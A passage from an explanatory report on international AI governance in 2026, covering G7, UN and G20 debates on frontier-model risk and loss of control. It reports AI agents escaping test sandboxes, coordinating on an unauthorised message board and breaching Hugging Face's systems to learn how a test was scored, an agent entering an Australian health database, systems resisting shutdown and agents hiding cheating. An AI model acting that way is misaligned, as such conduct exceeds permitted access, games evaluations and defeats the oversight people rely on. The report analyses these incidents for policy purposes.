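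Amodei and Hassabis called for a more ambitious measure, a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI, according to a CNBC report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Canada was in favour. Altman suggested an international forum for testing. The coalition would write rules, whereas the trusted partners scheme would grant access, though Bitter treats them as one initiative.

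The companies had an interest in the coalition because it could spare them different rules in every market, and their own government would have the largest say in the rules. It could still be a good idea. Rules without American support would miss most of the companies that matter, and the United States might find a coalition of allies easier to accept than a role for the UN, which it had rejected the previous September.

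At the end of the summit, Macron announced plans for a platform on which democracies would set common standards for frontier models and share what they learned about security threats (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*). He said that the leaders had agreed on this and that ministers would meet in September to finalise the work.

### What the leaders adopted

The leaders unanimously adopted nine statements, on subjects ranging from cancer to migrant smuggling, but none on AI alone. They dealt with frontier models in three sentences of the G7's *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth*:

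- Finance ministers and central bank governors should "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, including those in finance, and consider its effects on productivity and jobs. They should do so with financial supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies.
- The G7's cyber expert group should share more information and identify best practices, "as appropriate".
- Cybersecurity agencies should talk more with the relevant G7 groups.

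Three of the guest countries, Egypt, Kenya and South Korea, also supported the statement. Brazil and India attended the summit, but the statement does not list them as supporters.

The leaders set no deadline for this work, and the passage does not mention biological weapons or loss of control. Some of the work had already begun. The cyber expert group had encouraged governments to monitor AI and deal with the cyber risks it creates, in a statement that HM Treasury (2025) published in October 2025. The request for more information sharing was the most useful of the three, because a flaw in a British bank's software is probably present in German banks too. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) accurately described the result as a pledge of closer coordination, with the trusted partners scheme still under discussion.

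Bitter credits the leaders with more than this, quoting an agreement on "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. Those words are not in the growth statement. They may come from the leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors, since the same sentence covers "algorithmic systems". If so, the leaders were concerned with what chatbots and social media do to children, and the sentence is poor evidence of an agreement on catastrophic risk.

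The summit did not settle the dispute over access either. Bitter reports that Macron expected progress within weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in October that it had tested Mythos 5 in July, so at least one foreign institution did get access. Either the ban had ended by then or Washington had made an exception. In both cases, the G7 had no rule to prevent another such ban.

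### Canada's technology stability board

Canada went further than the Evian texts by proposing a new organisation. On 22 September its AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke to his G7 counterparts about an international "technology stability board", which would evaluate models before their release. BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports that he had also raised AI safety with other G20 countries four days earlier. Carney, who chaired the Financial Stability Board (FSB) from 2011 to 2018, had said the week before that a similar global body would make sense.

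When the FSB works, it is because its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators, which can apply an agreed standard under their own laws. A technology board would need members with similar powers over AI developers, but Bailey had just warned that many countries had no system for managing advanced models. If the board judged a new American model unsafe, only the US government could stop its release.

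Canada was talking to both the G7 and the G20. The FSB grew out of the G20, so China is a member. A board that grew out of the G7 could start sooner, but it would probably have no Chinese members and no way to test Chinese models before release. It could still download any models that their makers published.

In September, Solomon reported talks but no agreement. Canada and the United Kingdom took a smaller step on 13 October, when he visited London and they renewed an existing partnership on AI security, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026).

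### The digital ministers name loss of control

The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October, hosted by France's minister for AI, to discuss AI security and the protection of young people online. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined for the second subject only, so only the seven G7 countries, the EU and the OECD discussed frontier models. Afterwards France issued a chair's statement on AI security, and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published a provisional Japanese translation, which 春夏冬 describes in detail. English phrases quoted here from the statement, such as "unique role", are therefore translated from the Japanese translation.

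The statement divides the risks of frontier models into two classes. The first is cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. The second is misuse by malicious actors to carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. The term "loss of control" did not appear in the G7's 2023 code of conduct. Its use in a G7 document, after a meeting in which the United States took part, was new and important.

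The ministers also discussed what providers of frontier models could do to identify, assess and reduce these risks at every stage of development, both before and after a model goes on the market. Including the period before release is welcome, because some of the worst risks arise then. A company may use a new model internally for weeks to write code, with access to the company's computers, before any customer sees it. Monitoring that begins at release would miss an escape during those weeks. But the ministers did not oblige any company to take such measures.

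On incidents, the statement calls for G7 members to take a coordinated and convergent approach to understanding, identifying and sharing information. This is difficult because members may define incidents differently. If American officials count an agent's failed attempt to leave a test environment as an incident, and Japanese officials count only harm to outsiders, their lists will not be comparable and each country may miss the other's early warnings. The ministers wanted to rely on existing work, including the network of national AI safety institutes, technical standards bodies and the Hiroshima reporting framework, with developers and independent experts cooperating voluntarily. 春夏冬 notes that this suits Japan, which can contribute a framework it already runs without having to argue over the design of a new institution.

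A footnote to the statement lists four existing G7 channels: the digital and technology working group; the cybersecurity working group, made up of national cybersecurity agencies; the cyber expert group, made up of specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities; and the Ise-Shima Cyber Group. The last, named after a 2016 summit in Japan, is part of the foreign ministries' G7 work under the French presidency.

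An emergency could involve all four channels at once. If an AI agent escaped from a laboratory and began hacking banks, the cybersecurity agencies would look for the flaw it was using and the financial experts would warn the banks. Digital ministries would probably deal with the developer, while diplomats dealt with the countries under attack. None of the four groups is in charge, and each might hold information that the others needed.

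The ministers therefore considered creating a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the different parts of the G7, including during serious, fast-moving incidents involving a frontier model. This was the closest the statement came to the platform that Macron had promised in June. The idea is sensible, since such a group might save hours in a crisis if its members already knew one another and had the authority to share what they knew. But the ministers had not committed to it, and the United States takes over the G7 presidency in January 2027, so the Trump administration will have a large say in whether the group ever meets.

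### Why a chair's statement is weaker than a declaration

The same ministers had produced a stronger kind of document on 29 May, when the G7 (2026) issued a declaration in Paris that opens "We, the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers". The British government's page for the *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026) describes the text as "agreed" and lists AI safety among the subjects of its commitments.

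Every government has to accept every sentence of an agreed declaration before ministers can issue it. Critics can later hold each government to the text, and officials can cite it at home when they ask for money or new laws. A chair's statement, by contrast, is the host's own account of a meeting. France wrote that its presidency had recognised the risks as global, that the ministers had discussed measures and that members had been able to consider options. An American official could truthfully say afterwards that the United States had promised nothing. Groups that track compliance, such as the G7 Research Group, would also have little to measure, because the statement contained no commitments.

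The weaker form's one advantage is that no single member can strike out a sentence. It is unclear whether France chose it because someone objected to an agreed text or because there was no time to negotiate one. The statement is good evidence that the ministers discussed loss of control, but much weaker evidence that all seven governments want to act on it.

### The Paris call of 9 November

Three weeks later France tried a different approach and invited anyone willing to sign. On 9 November Macron brought together about fifty heads of government, company bosses and researchers, at the Élysée Palace and by video. Among them were Altman, Amodei and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) came out that evening. The signatories cite as groundwork the Hiroshima Process, the Evian meeting, a Security Council meeting in September and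 a separate appeal, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, but the Paris Call is not a G7 text.

Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text of the declaration, which makes three commitments. The first is to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including misuse and risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. If they do this well, outsiders could compare how often two companies' models try to get round the same restriction, which they can't do with the companies' Hiroshima reports.

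The second commitment is about responsibility, most of which falls on developers. They commit to disclose known risks and to have a way to shut down a model's operations, even during training and internal use. They also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing an open model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Governments recognise that the law needs to settle who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Settling this could matter a good deal, because companies have a stronger reason to prevent a disaster if they expect to pay for it.

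The third commitment is to share information and build early-warning systems. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, incidents of lost control, and signs that serious harm may be coming. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, who should be able to report systemic risks without legal or professional retaliation.

These commitments are more specific about loss of control than the G7's 2023 code, but they have large gaps. If an agent copied itself from a signatory's computers to rented servers in another country, the company's promise would not cover the copies, because it applies only to operations "within their control". The signatories did not set a deadline for reporting incidents or name an office to receive the reports. They agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. They also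 promised strict compliance with the safety standards of "competent national authorities", but this promise has little effect in a country without such standards.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call lacked teeth. The signatories did not agree on a level of danger at which all of them would hold a model back. The call lets OpenAI and Anthropic keep their own separate thresholds. One company could therefore release a model that another would have withheld, and both could claim to have complied with the call.

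The declaration's text and list of signatories vary between government websites. The French and Dutch versions mention an urgent need for results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits verification, perhaps because Canada posted an earlier draft.

| | Canada's list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
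|---|---|---|
| G7 members | Canada, France | Canada, France, Japan, United Kingdom |
| Other countries | Bahrain, Finland, Netherlands, Norway | Bahrain, Finland, Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Synthesia, Sakana AI | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society groups | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

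The statement was still open to endorsement, according to the Canadian page, so Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom very probably joined after the first list came out. That would bring the number of G7 endorsers to four. Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, is missing from the Dutch list, which is harder to explain and may be a mistake. Britain seems to have taken the subject seriously. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that the British government wants to bring international AI standards to the G20 in 2027.

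Macron wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments "from everyone", but Google, Meta and China did not sign, and neither did the United States, though Bessent took part. Germany and Italy are on neither list, although a company from each country signed. OpenAI and Anthropic have made promises to governments that mostly have no authority over them, and the United States, which does have authority over them, has promised nothing. Their signatures still have some value, because employees, customers and journalists can now quote the companies' words back at them.

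### A "unique role" without China

The chair's statement in October stressed that the G7 could play a "unique role" in coordinating like-minded countries on the security of frontier models. There is a reasonable case for this, since the group is small, its officials already work together on cybersecurity and finance, and most of the leading developers outside China are based in its member countries. Its members can also share secrets. A government that learns of an unrepaired flaw in power station software can tell the other six members with some confidence that they will fix it and not exploit it. It could not have that confidence if it told the whole G20, let alone the UN.

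The objection is that a club without China may deepen the rivalry that makes advanced AI so dangerous. Bitter writes that the framework "excludes China altogether", and that Evian left its claim to universal legitimacy unanswered. The exclusion was also deliberate. Macron wanted to keep frontier models out of the hands of "authoritarian regimes", and sources quoted by The National presented the trusted partners scheme as a way to stop China from catching up.

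Chinese banks run much of the same software as European ones. If Europeans can use the best American models to find flaws in it and Chinese engineers can't, the Chinese government has a strong reason to build or steal a comparable model as fast as possible. It will also tend to see G7 safety standards as a way to hold China back, even where the standards are sound. American developers can then point to China's progress as a reason not to slow down.

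Supporters of the G7 can reply that China would be racing anyway, and that an agreement among seven governments, if it covered the American companies, would reduce the danger from most of the world's leading models without waiting for Beijing. This is a good answer in principle, but it depends on the United States, which in 2026 did not sign even the voluntary Paris call. The other six members have useful cybersecurity agencies and some good smaller developers, but they cannot make rules for OpenAI or Google's American operations.

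The objection is also stronger for loss of control than for misuse. Details of how to break into a bank or make a pathogen are dangerous in the wrong hands, so it makes sense to discuss them within a small group of allies. But every country is safer if Chinese laboratories also have methods for detecting that an AI agent is evading its supervisors, or for reliably shutting one down. Some of the same research may also make models more capable, so governments would have to decide what to hold back.

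The G7 can include China in its discussions when it chooses to. On 11 June, the day before the American ban, its members and partner countries held a video conference with China on global economic imbalances. Macron said it was the first of its kind in more than twenty years. They could use the same format to discuss how to contain a runaway agent, and this would not require giving China access to any American model.

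## July to December 2026: the UN debates loss of control

### The Scientific Panel's first report

While the G7 governments were arguing over who could use American models, the UN's Scientific Panel was finishing its first report, which it published on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the General Assembly appointed its members. Its two chairs, chosen by the members, were Yoshua Bengio, who had addressed the Security Council the year before, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

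The 40 members ran no experiments of their own, because the Assembly had told them to review existing research. They called the result preliminary and planned to add to it through consultations and shorter briefs. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* covers seven domains:

1. the science of AI and where it is heading;
2. uses in science, health, education and agriculture;
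3. the economy;
4. security, systems and the environment;
5. human rights, information and democracy;
6. culture, personal autonomy and child safety;
7. the management, governance and reliability of AI.

Catastrophic risk falls mainly under the fourth and seventh, so it was only one of many subjects in the report. It still shaped the Panel's central warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. According to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026), the experts found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that some already do not. Rudaw, a Kurdish broadcaster, reported that they also found that some systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down and that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems were lacking. A UN timeline on un.dk quotes the Panel as warning that AI could "cause catastrophic harm".

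The lack of a guarantee matters mainly because nobody can estimate how often an AI agent will fail in a new situation. Aircraft makers cannot guarantee that an engine will never fail either, but they can estimate how often engines fail, because engineers understand the causes and have records of millions of flights. Ressa added that the risks to societies, security and the human species were already "too high". That is a judgement about acceptable risk, which the Panel's terms leave to governments.

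The Panel also estimated how fast agents are improving. Business Standard (2026) reports its finding that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months. If complexity is measured by how long a task takes a person, then:

task length after *t* months = starting length × 2^(*t* ÷ doubling time)

An agent that can manage a one-hour task today could manage a task of about 11 hours in two years if the doubling time is seven months, or 64 hours (eight working days) if it is four months. In November, METR estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months for tasks that were mostly software, which is shorter than any in the Panel's range. Task length matters for control because a supervisor can read through an hour's work but will probably only sample eight days' worth.

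The experts acknowledged that governments need evidence before they act but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear, and they had no solution. The High-level Advisory Body faced the same problem in 2024 and recommended waiting while scientists monitored the risks. The scientists now reported that monitoring might not be enough, but the Panel is not allowed to tell governments what to do instead.

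Not everyone at the launch put loss of control first. United Nations quotes Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy for technology, on the danger that AI's benefits go to places that already have institutions, skills and data, while other places lose jobs and become dependent. UN News (2026) also emphasised that a few governments and companies hold the most powerful systems. These worries are more familiar to most UN members, and were bound to take up much of the discussion in Geneva the following week.

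### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July, and the Panel presented its findings. According to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings, Guterres set out four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Participants stressed science-based cooperation as a way to address problems of trust, equity and access.

The priority on red lines stands out because the General Assembly had not included prohibitions among the Dialogue's seven subjects. Guterres was in effect taking up the public appeal of September 2025 for a list of forbidden AI behaviours. But his priorities also reflected an old division among the UN's members over whether protection from AI, through safety and red lines, should come before building the capacity to get more of it. The two-day Dialogue was too short to settle this.

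The report came out on a Wednesday and the Dialogue opened the following Monday, which gave delegates two full working days to read it. The Panel's website offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full report only in English and French. A diplomat who works in Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish would have had to rely on the summary.

The Dialogue produced no binding commitments, as the Assembly's terms had ensured. The month's most important event for the UN's work on loss of control happened at an American AI company.

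### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. The agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. METR, which also investigated, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

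Other cases included an incident in May at RubyGems, a public library of software, in which OpenAI confirmed its agents had been involved. Anthropic reported four more in which Claude models reached real outside systems during similar tests.

### The Panel's brief of 21 September

The Panel did not wait for its next yearly report, due in May 2027. It used its right to publish short briefs and released one about the breach on 21 September, as world leaders were arriving in New York. The press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes Bengio on three conditions that researchers had long thought could together lead to loss of control. Each can be found in the July breach:

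- **A misaligned goal.** OpenAI wanted the agents to take the test within its limits. They wanted to know how it was scored, and went outside those limits to find out.
- **The capability to pursue it.** They could find flaws in software, exploit them and divide the work among hundreds of agents.
- **An environment that allows it.** The sandboxes had gaps, and the agents could communicate without permission.

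If any one of the three conditions had been missing, the breach would probably not have happened. Agents with no tendency to leave the sandbox would not have tried, weaker agents would have failed, and a properly sealed sandbox would have held even strong agents that kept trying. A developer that wants to prevent a repeat can therefore work on whichever condition is easiest to change, usually the environment.

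The Panel's immediate lesson from the incident is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are improving more slowly than capabilities. Its graver concern is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Better safeguards will be enough if weak security is the only problem, but if training can also produce such agents, those safeguards may work for a while and then fail, because a more capable agent can study them and plan around them.

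The summer's incidents are very strong evidence that current agents will sometimes break rules to get a task done. They are weaker and more mixed evidence that training gives agents lasting aims of their own. These agents had been set a hacking test, so their hacking is less surprising than it would have been if they had been booking flights. Bengio told the Security Council that agents had changed their answers to hide their cheating, but Anthropic found recklessness and no attempt at concealment in its own four cases. The Panel's statement that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" is therefore bolder than the rest of its argument.

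The brief separates what happened in July from what more capable agents might do by the same mechanisms, and the Panel does not predict a severe loss of control. But the Panel does not find the uncertainty reassuring, since the fact that someone stopped these agents does not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones.

Whether the breach was a loss of control depends on how strictly one applies the Panel's definition. Nobody constrained the agents for several days, but people eventually stopped them. It seems fair to call this a temporary and local loss of control, as opposed to a catastrophic one that nobody could end.

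The Panel also thinks governments now have to deal with agents as well as models. A model that is harmless in a chat window may behave quite differently when a company runs 700 copies of it that can use the internet and message each other. Qinghua Lu, a member of the Panel, calls for "system-level assurance", meaning checks on both the AI and everything around it. She points out that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity already use incident reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of protection, but she doubts these will be enough for agents that are hard to monitor.

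The last step of the argument mattered most to the diplomats. The Panel suggests that AI safety "may be becoming" a problem of collective security, and not only of how companies run themselves, because a failure inside one company can spread to other organisations and countries. Collective security, the idea behind the UN Charter, means that a threat to one state is the concern of all. Two days later, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The case illustrates the Panel's point, since Australians bore some of the consequences but had no say in how an American company contained its agents.

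The word "may" matters because a breached database is a crime but far from a threat to international peace, and most cyberattacks never reach the Security Council. The claim depends on what more capable agents could do, for which there is the least evidence. Still, if governments accept it, they have a legal reason to bring AI safety to the Council, the only UN body that can bind them all.

### Conflicts of interest on the Panel

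Four days after the brief came out, the British news site Byline Times published an investigation that questioned the Panel's independence. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose systems the Panel was assessing, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

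The Assembly's rules made this likely, because they require candidates to disclose their interests but do not exclude people who have them. Much research on AI safety depends on a few wealthy donors who have also invested in AI companies, so excluding everyone with such ties would have kept many of the people who know the subject best off the panel.

The Panel was harsh on OpenAI, which suggests that it was not indebted to OpenAI's backers but does not entirely rule out a conflict of interest. Anthropic's backers could benefit from a critical report on a rival, and critics of the industry have long suspected that talk of all-powerful AI helps to sell it. The Panel could address most of these concerns by publishing its members' declarations of interest in full and having members stand aside when they have a stake in a company under discussion. The UN does not review or approve the Panel's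 findings, which protects the experts from governments but leaves them to police themselves.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 14 September, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wrote to states and AI developers asking for urgent action against "unprecedented risks", according to CNA's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). In the General Assembly's annual debate, 128 of 194 speakers raised AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Guterres listed runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality.

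On 21 September Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal to keep the most advanced models under human control. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) makes three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
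2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has the expertise to evaluate AI.
3. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The first request is addressed to companies, but only a law can make testing mandatory in any useful sense, since a company can change its own rules. The second brings back the sharing of serious incidents, which the General Assembly removed from the Global Dialogue's purposes in 2025.

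The third goes furthest. Suppose states had agreed on a threshold, such as an agent that can copy itself to outside computers and keep running there, and testers in Singapore found that a new American model had crossed it. The institution could check the result with methods that all its members accepted, and then call governments together. No international body currently has the job of doing either.

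But calling a meeting would not stop the model. The leaders did not ask for a power to license, inspect or halt anything, and "enabling" verification could mean only publishing good methods for others to use. They set no date or threshold, and did not say who would declare that a model had crossed a threshold. The Advisory Body had left that question open too. In 2024 it had also decided against proposing an agency with powers to monitor and enforce, but two years later heads of government were publicly asking the UN's members to look into a body with some of those functions.

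The first signatories were leaders or ministers from 20 countries (Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates) and the president of the European Commission. By the next day there were 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), and the appeal remained open to others.

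This group is more varied than the G7, with members on five continents, but the countries that matter most, including the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India, had not signed by 22 September. Only three of the Security Council's fifteen members, Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia, were among the first signatories, and none of them has a veto. Britain's absence is puzzling because its prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency.

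### The Security Council meets on 23 September

In September, France used its presidency of the Council to call a ministerial meeting on AI and international security. The Council had discussed AI before, but this was its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke first.

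Bengio gave the harshest warning, telling ambassadors that agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and taken actions that would be crimes if a human had committed them. He knew that many people suspected the companies of exaggerating for publicity, but said that independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. He described the danger as one that "none can contain alone" (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). He named three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He asked for a licensing system for frontier AI, a common definition and reporting method for AI incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

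He also rejected the companies' argument that competition leaves them no choice. "The race is not a law of nature," he said. He argued that the companies had created it through their own choices, and that those that say they would slow down if they could are able to do so. This is only partly fair. A company that slowed down alone would lose customers and influence without making the world much safer. The companies could all slow down together, and they would find that easier if governments required it.

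Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose agents had caused the July breach, said that "we could lose control of the future to AI". According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he thought companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. Taken literally, this is a demanding test that would put the burden of proof on the developer. Bengio had just told the same meeting that the companies "offer no convincing technical solutions". Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast reporting and classification of incidents, and secure channels for warning governments and operators of power or water systems about new threats. He did not say who should decide whether a company's evidence was strong enough.

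Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave the most detailed programme. He proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed ways for states to evaluate frontier models and verify each other's promises, and common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a notification system for incidents that affect global security. Proposing the ban is politically shrewd, but the ban would add little by itself because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids states to develop such weapons by any means. The convention has no inspectors, so the proposal for evaluation and verification would change more.

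Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company that was breached, differed from the others in emphasis. He thought the biggest risk was an imbalance of power, both between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He warned against science-fiction imagery and asked for wider use of open-source tools. He also suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. With these records, investigators would have learned much sooner how the July attack worked. But attackers can also learn the same methods from them, so someone would have to decide what to remove before the traces are shared.

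All four briefers wanted some form of international incident reporting, one of the least intrusive measures available.

The governments did not agree. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and said that the international community must now regulate AI. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026) reports that he wanted capabilities to develop no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control them, and that he called for rules within the UN. France justified the Council's involvement by arguing that AI makes cyber, biological and chemical expertise more widely available, which is an argument about misuse. The Council is used to dealing with weapons, but not with agents that have their own aims.

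Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the companies were telling governments "in stark terms" that they could not be left to prevent disaster. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he added, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He wanted companies to be transparent and governments to be better prepared for accidents. He said Britain would seek a single set of global standards through the G20. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, warned that hesitation could become "tomorrow's catastrophe".

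Speaking for the United States, Michael Kratsios repeated the previous year's refusal. He said concerns about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with a "new global governance structure", and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Instead, he offered allies and partners a share in the technology's benefits. The American position has some merit, because Washington can regulate its own companies faster than 193 states can negotiate a treaty, and a global body would give its rivals a say in how American companies work. But Kratsios did not propose strict national rules instead. Under his offer, a country such as Australia, whose database an American agent had entered, would get access to the technology but no influence over how its makers contain it.

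China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security. He warned against "banding together into a petty us-vs.-them clique" and against unnamed powers seeking "digital hegemony". The G7's plans for a platform of democracies and for trusted partners fit the description well, though he did not name the group. He said that every country should be free to choose its own AI and that governments should promote open-source models. China's leading companies release much of their work in this form. Open models spread the benefits of AI and let poorer countries avoid dependence on American suppliers, but they are also the hardest to control once they turn out to be dangerous.

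Russia's representative agreed that humans must control AI but wanted each state to choose its own controls. The representative also wanted international talks to be held among governments and to proceed by consensus.

France and Britain wanted international rules, the United States and Russia opposed giving an international body authority over AI, and China wanted cooperation without exclusive Western groups. Both sides had vetoes, so a resolution was unlikely. The meeting was a briefing, which does not require members to decide anything, and the accounts by the Associated Press, Xinhua and the Center on International Cooperation record no resolution or joint statement. Macron's Paris Call of 9 November listed the meeting as part of its groundwork but cited no text from it.

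### After September

The Paris Call included much of what the briefers had asked for, such as common evaluations and the sharing of information about incidents. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway endorsed both the Paris Call and the Nordic appeal. Britain, France and Japan endorsed the Paris Call but had not signed the Nordic appeal by 22 September, perhaps partly because the Paris Call's wording on institutions was weaker. Its endorsers agreed to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help, and the text did not call on them to consider a new international institution under the UN.

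Guterres kept pressing for one framework for everybody. On 24 November he told the Security Council, in a debate on conflict resolution, that governments should agree on common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and the safeguards those risks require. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wanted them to work towards a multilateral framework "backed by credible and independent oversight". He said people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments hold the makers to account, and that AI companies should face the same standard. He also called the possible use of AI in nuclear command, which is outside the Scientific Panel's remit, "a recipe for catastrophe".

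The speech went further than the Call for Control, which does not mention independent oversight of a global framework. But a Secretary-General can only ask governments to act, and that can achieve little. For years Guterres had wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and in November 2026 he was still asking governments to start negotiating one.

His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will inherit both requests. The next fixed date is May 2027, when the Global Dialogue meets in New York with a new report from the Panel. This time the Dialogue's chairs must try to get governments to agree on common understandings. The Call's signatories could use that meeting to propose their institution. The General Assembly could then decide by majority vote to set up a negotiation, which the United States could oppose but not veto.

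## 2019 to 2026: the G20 from AI principles to the Miami summit

### The AI Principles of 2019

The G20 agreed on a text about AI four years before the Security Council first met on the subject. Its digital economy ministers adopted the G20 AI Principles in Tsukuba, Japan, on 9 June 2019. G20 leaders welcomed them at the Osaka summit three weeks later (G20, 2019). Ministers and leaders both called the principles non-binding.

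The ministers took nearly all of the text from the recommendation that the OECD had adopted in May. The OECD's 36 members and six other countries had backed that recommendation, according to *G20 and Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Washington research group CAIDP. China and Russia were not among them, but they did back the G20's version.

The G20 (2019) treated the two sections of the principles differently. It "supports" Section 1, which covers what "AI actors", the organisations and people who build or run AI systems, should do. It only "takes note of" Section 2, which covers what governments themselves should do. Diplomats use that phrase to acknowledge a text without endorsing it.

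This largely explains why China, Russia and the United States could all accept the text. Under Section 1, AI actors should respect "democratic values", a phrase that China and Russia would not normally welcome. But their safeguards need only be "appropriate to the context", and the ministers appointed nobody to judge what is appropriate. A police force that tracked dissidents with facial recognition would violate the spirit of the principles, but its government could still reply that the context required it.

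The United States had to concede less. Michael Kratsios, who later rejected global governance of AI at the Security Council, was already advising the White House on technology. Project DISCO's *OECD Endorses Governing Principles on Artificial Intelligence* quotes him calling the OECD's recommendation "a historic step". The recommendation suited a government that disliked regulation, because it encouraged states to adapt their rules to favour innovation and competition.

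In their accompanying statement, the G20 (2019) ministers listed several problems: changes in the labour market, privacy, security, ethics, new digital divides and a shortage of skills. They did not mention catastrophic risks.

### New Delhi, Rio and Johannesburg

The declarations of 2023, 2024 and 2025 are harder to excuse. When the leaders met in New Delhi in September 2023, ChatGPT had been available for more than nine months. They listed eleven matters that "must be addressed", including safety and "appropriate human oversight", but did not say who should address them. They promised a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" and further discussions on international governance. Ursula von der Leyen had suggested a body for AI similar to the UN's climate panel, but the leaders left it out of the declaration.

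The same declaration shows that the G20 can request specific work when it has an organisation to instruct. Finance ministries had been struggling with cyberattacks on banks, which each country reported differently. The leaders welcomed the Financial Stability Board's recommendations for making those reports more alike, and asked the Board for an action plan with timelines for a common format. The passage on AI makes no such request, because the G20 had no similar body to ask.

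The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) later scored the promise to promote cooperation and discussions on AI governance. All 19 countries and the EU got full marks, even though Russia was at war and the United States was restricting chip sales to China. The most likely explanation is that a government could keep the promise simply by taking part in talks.

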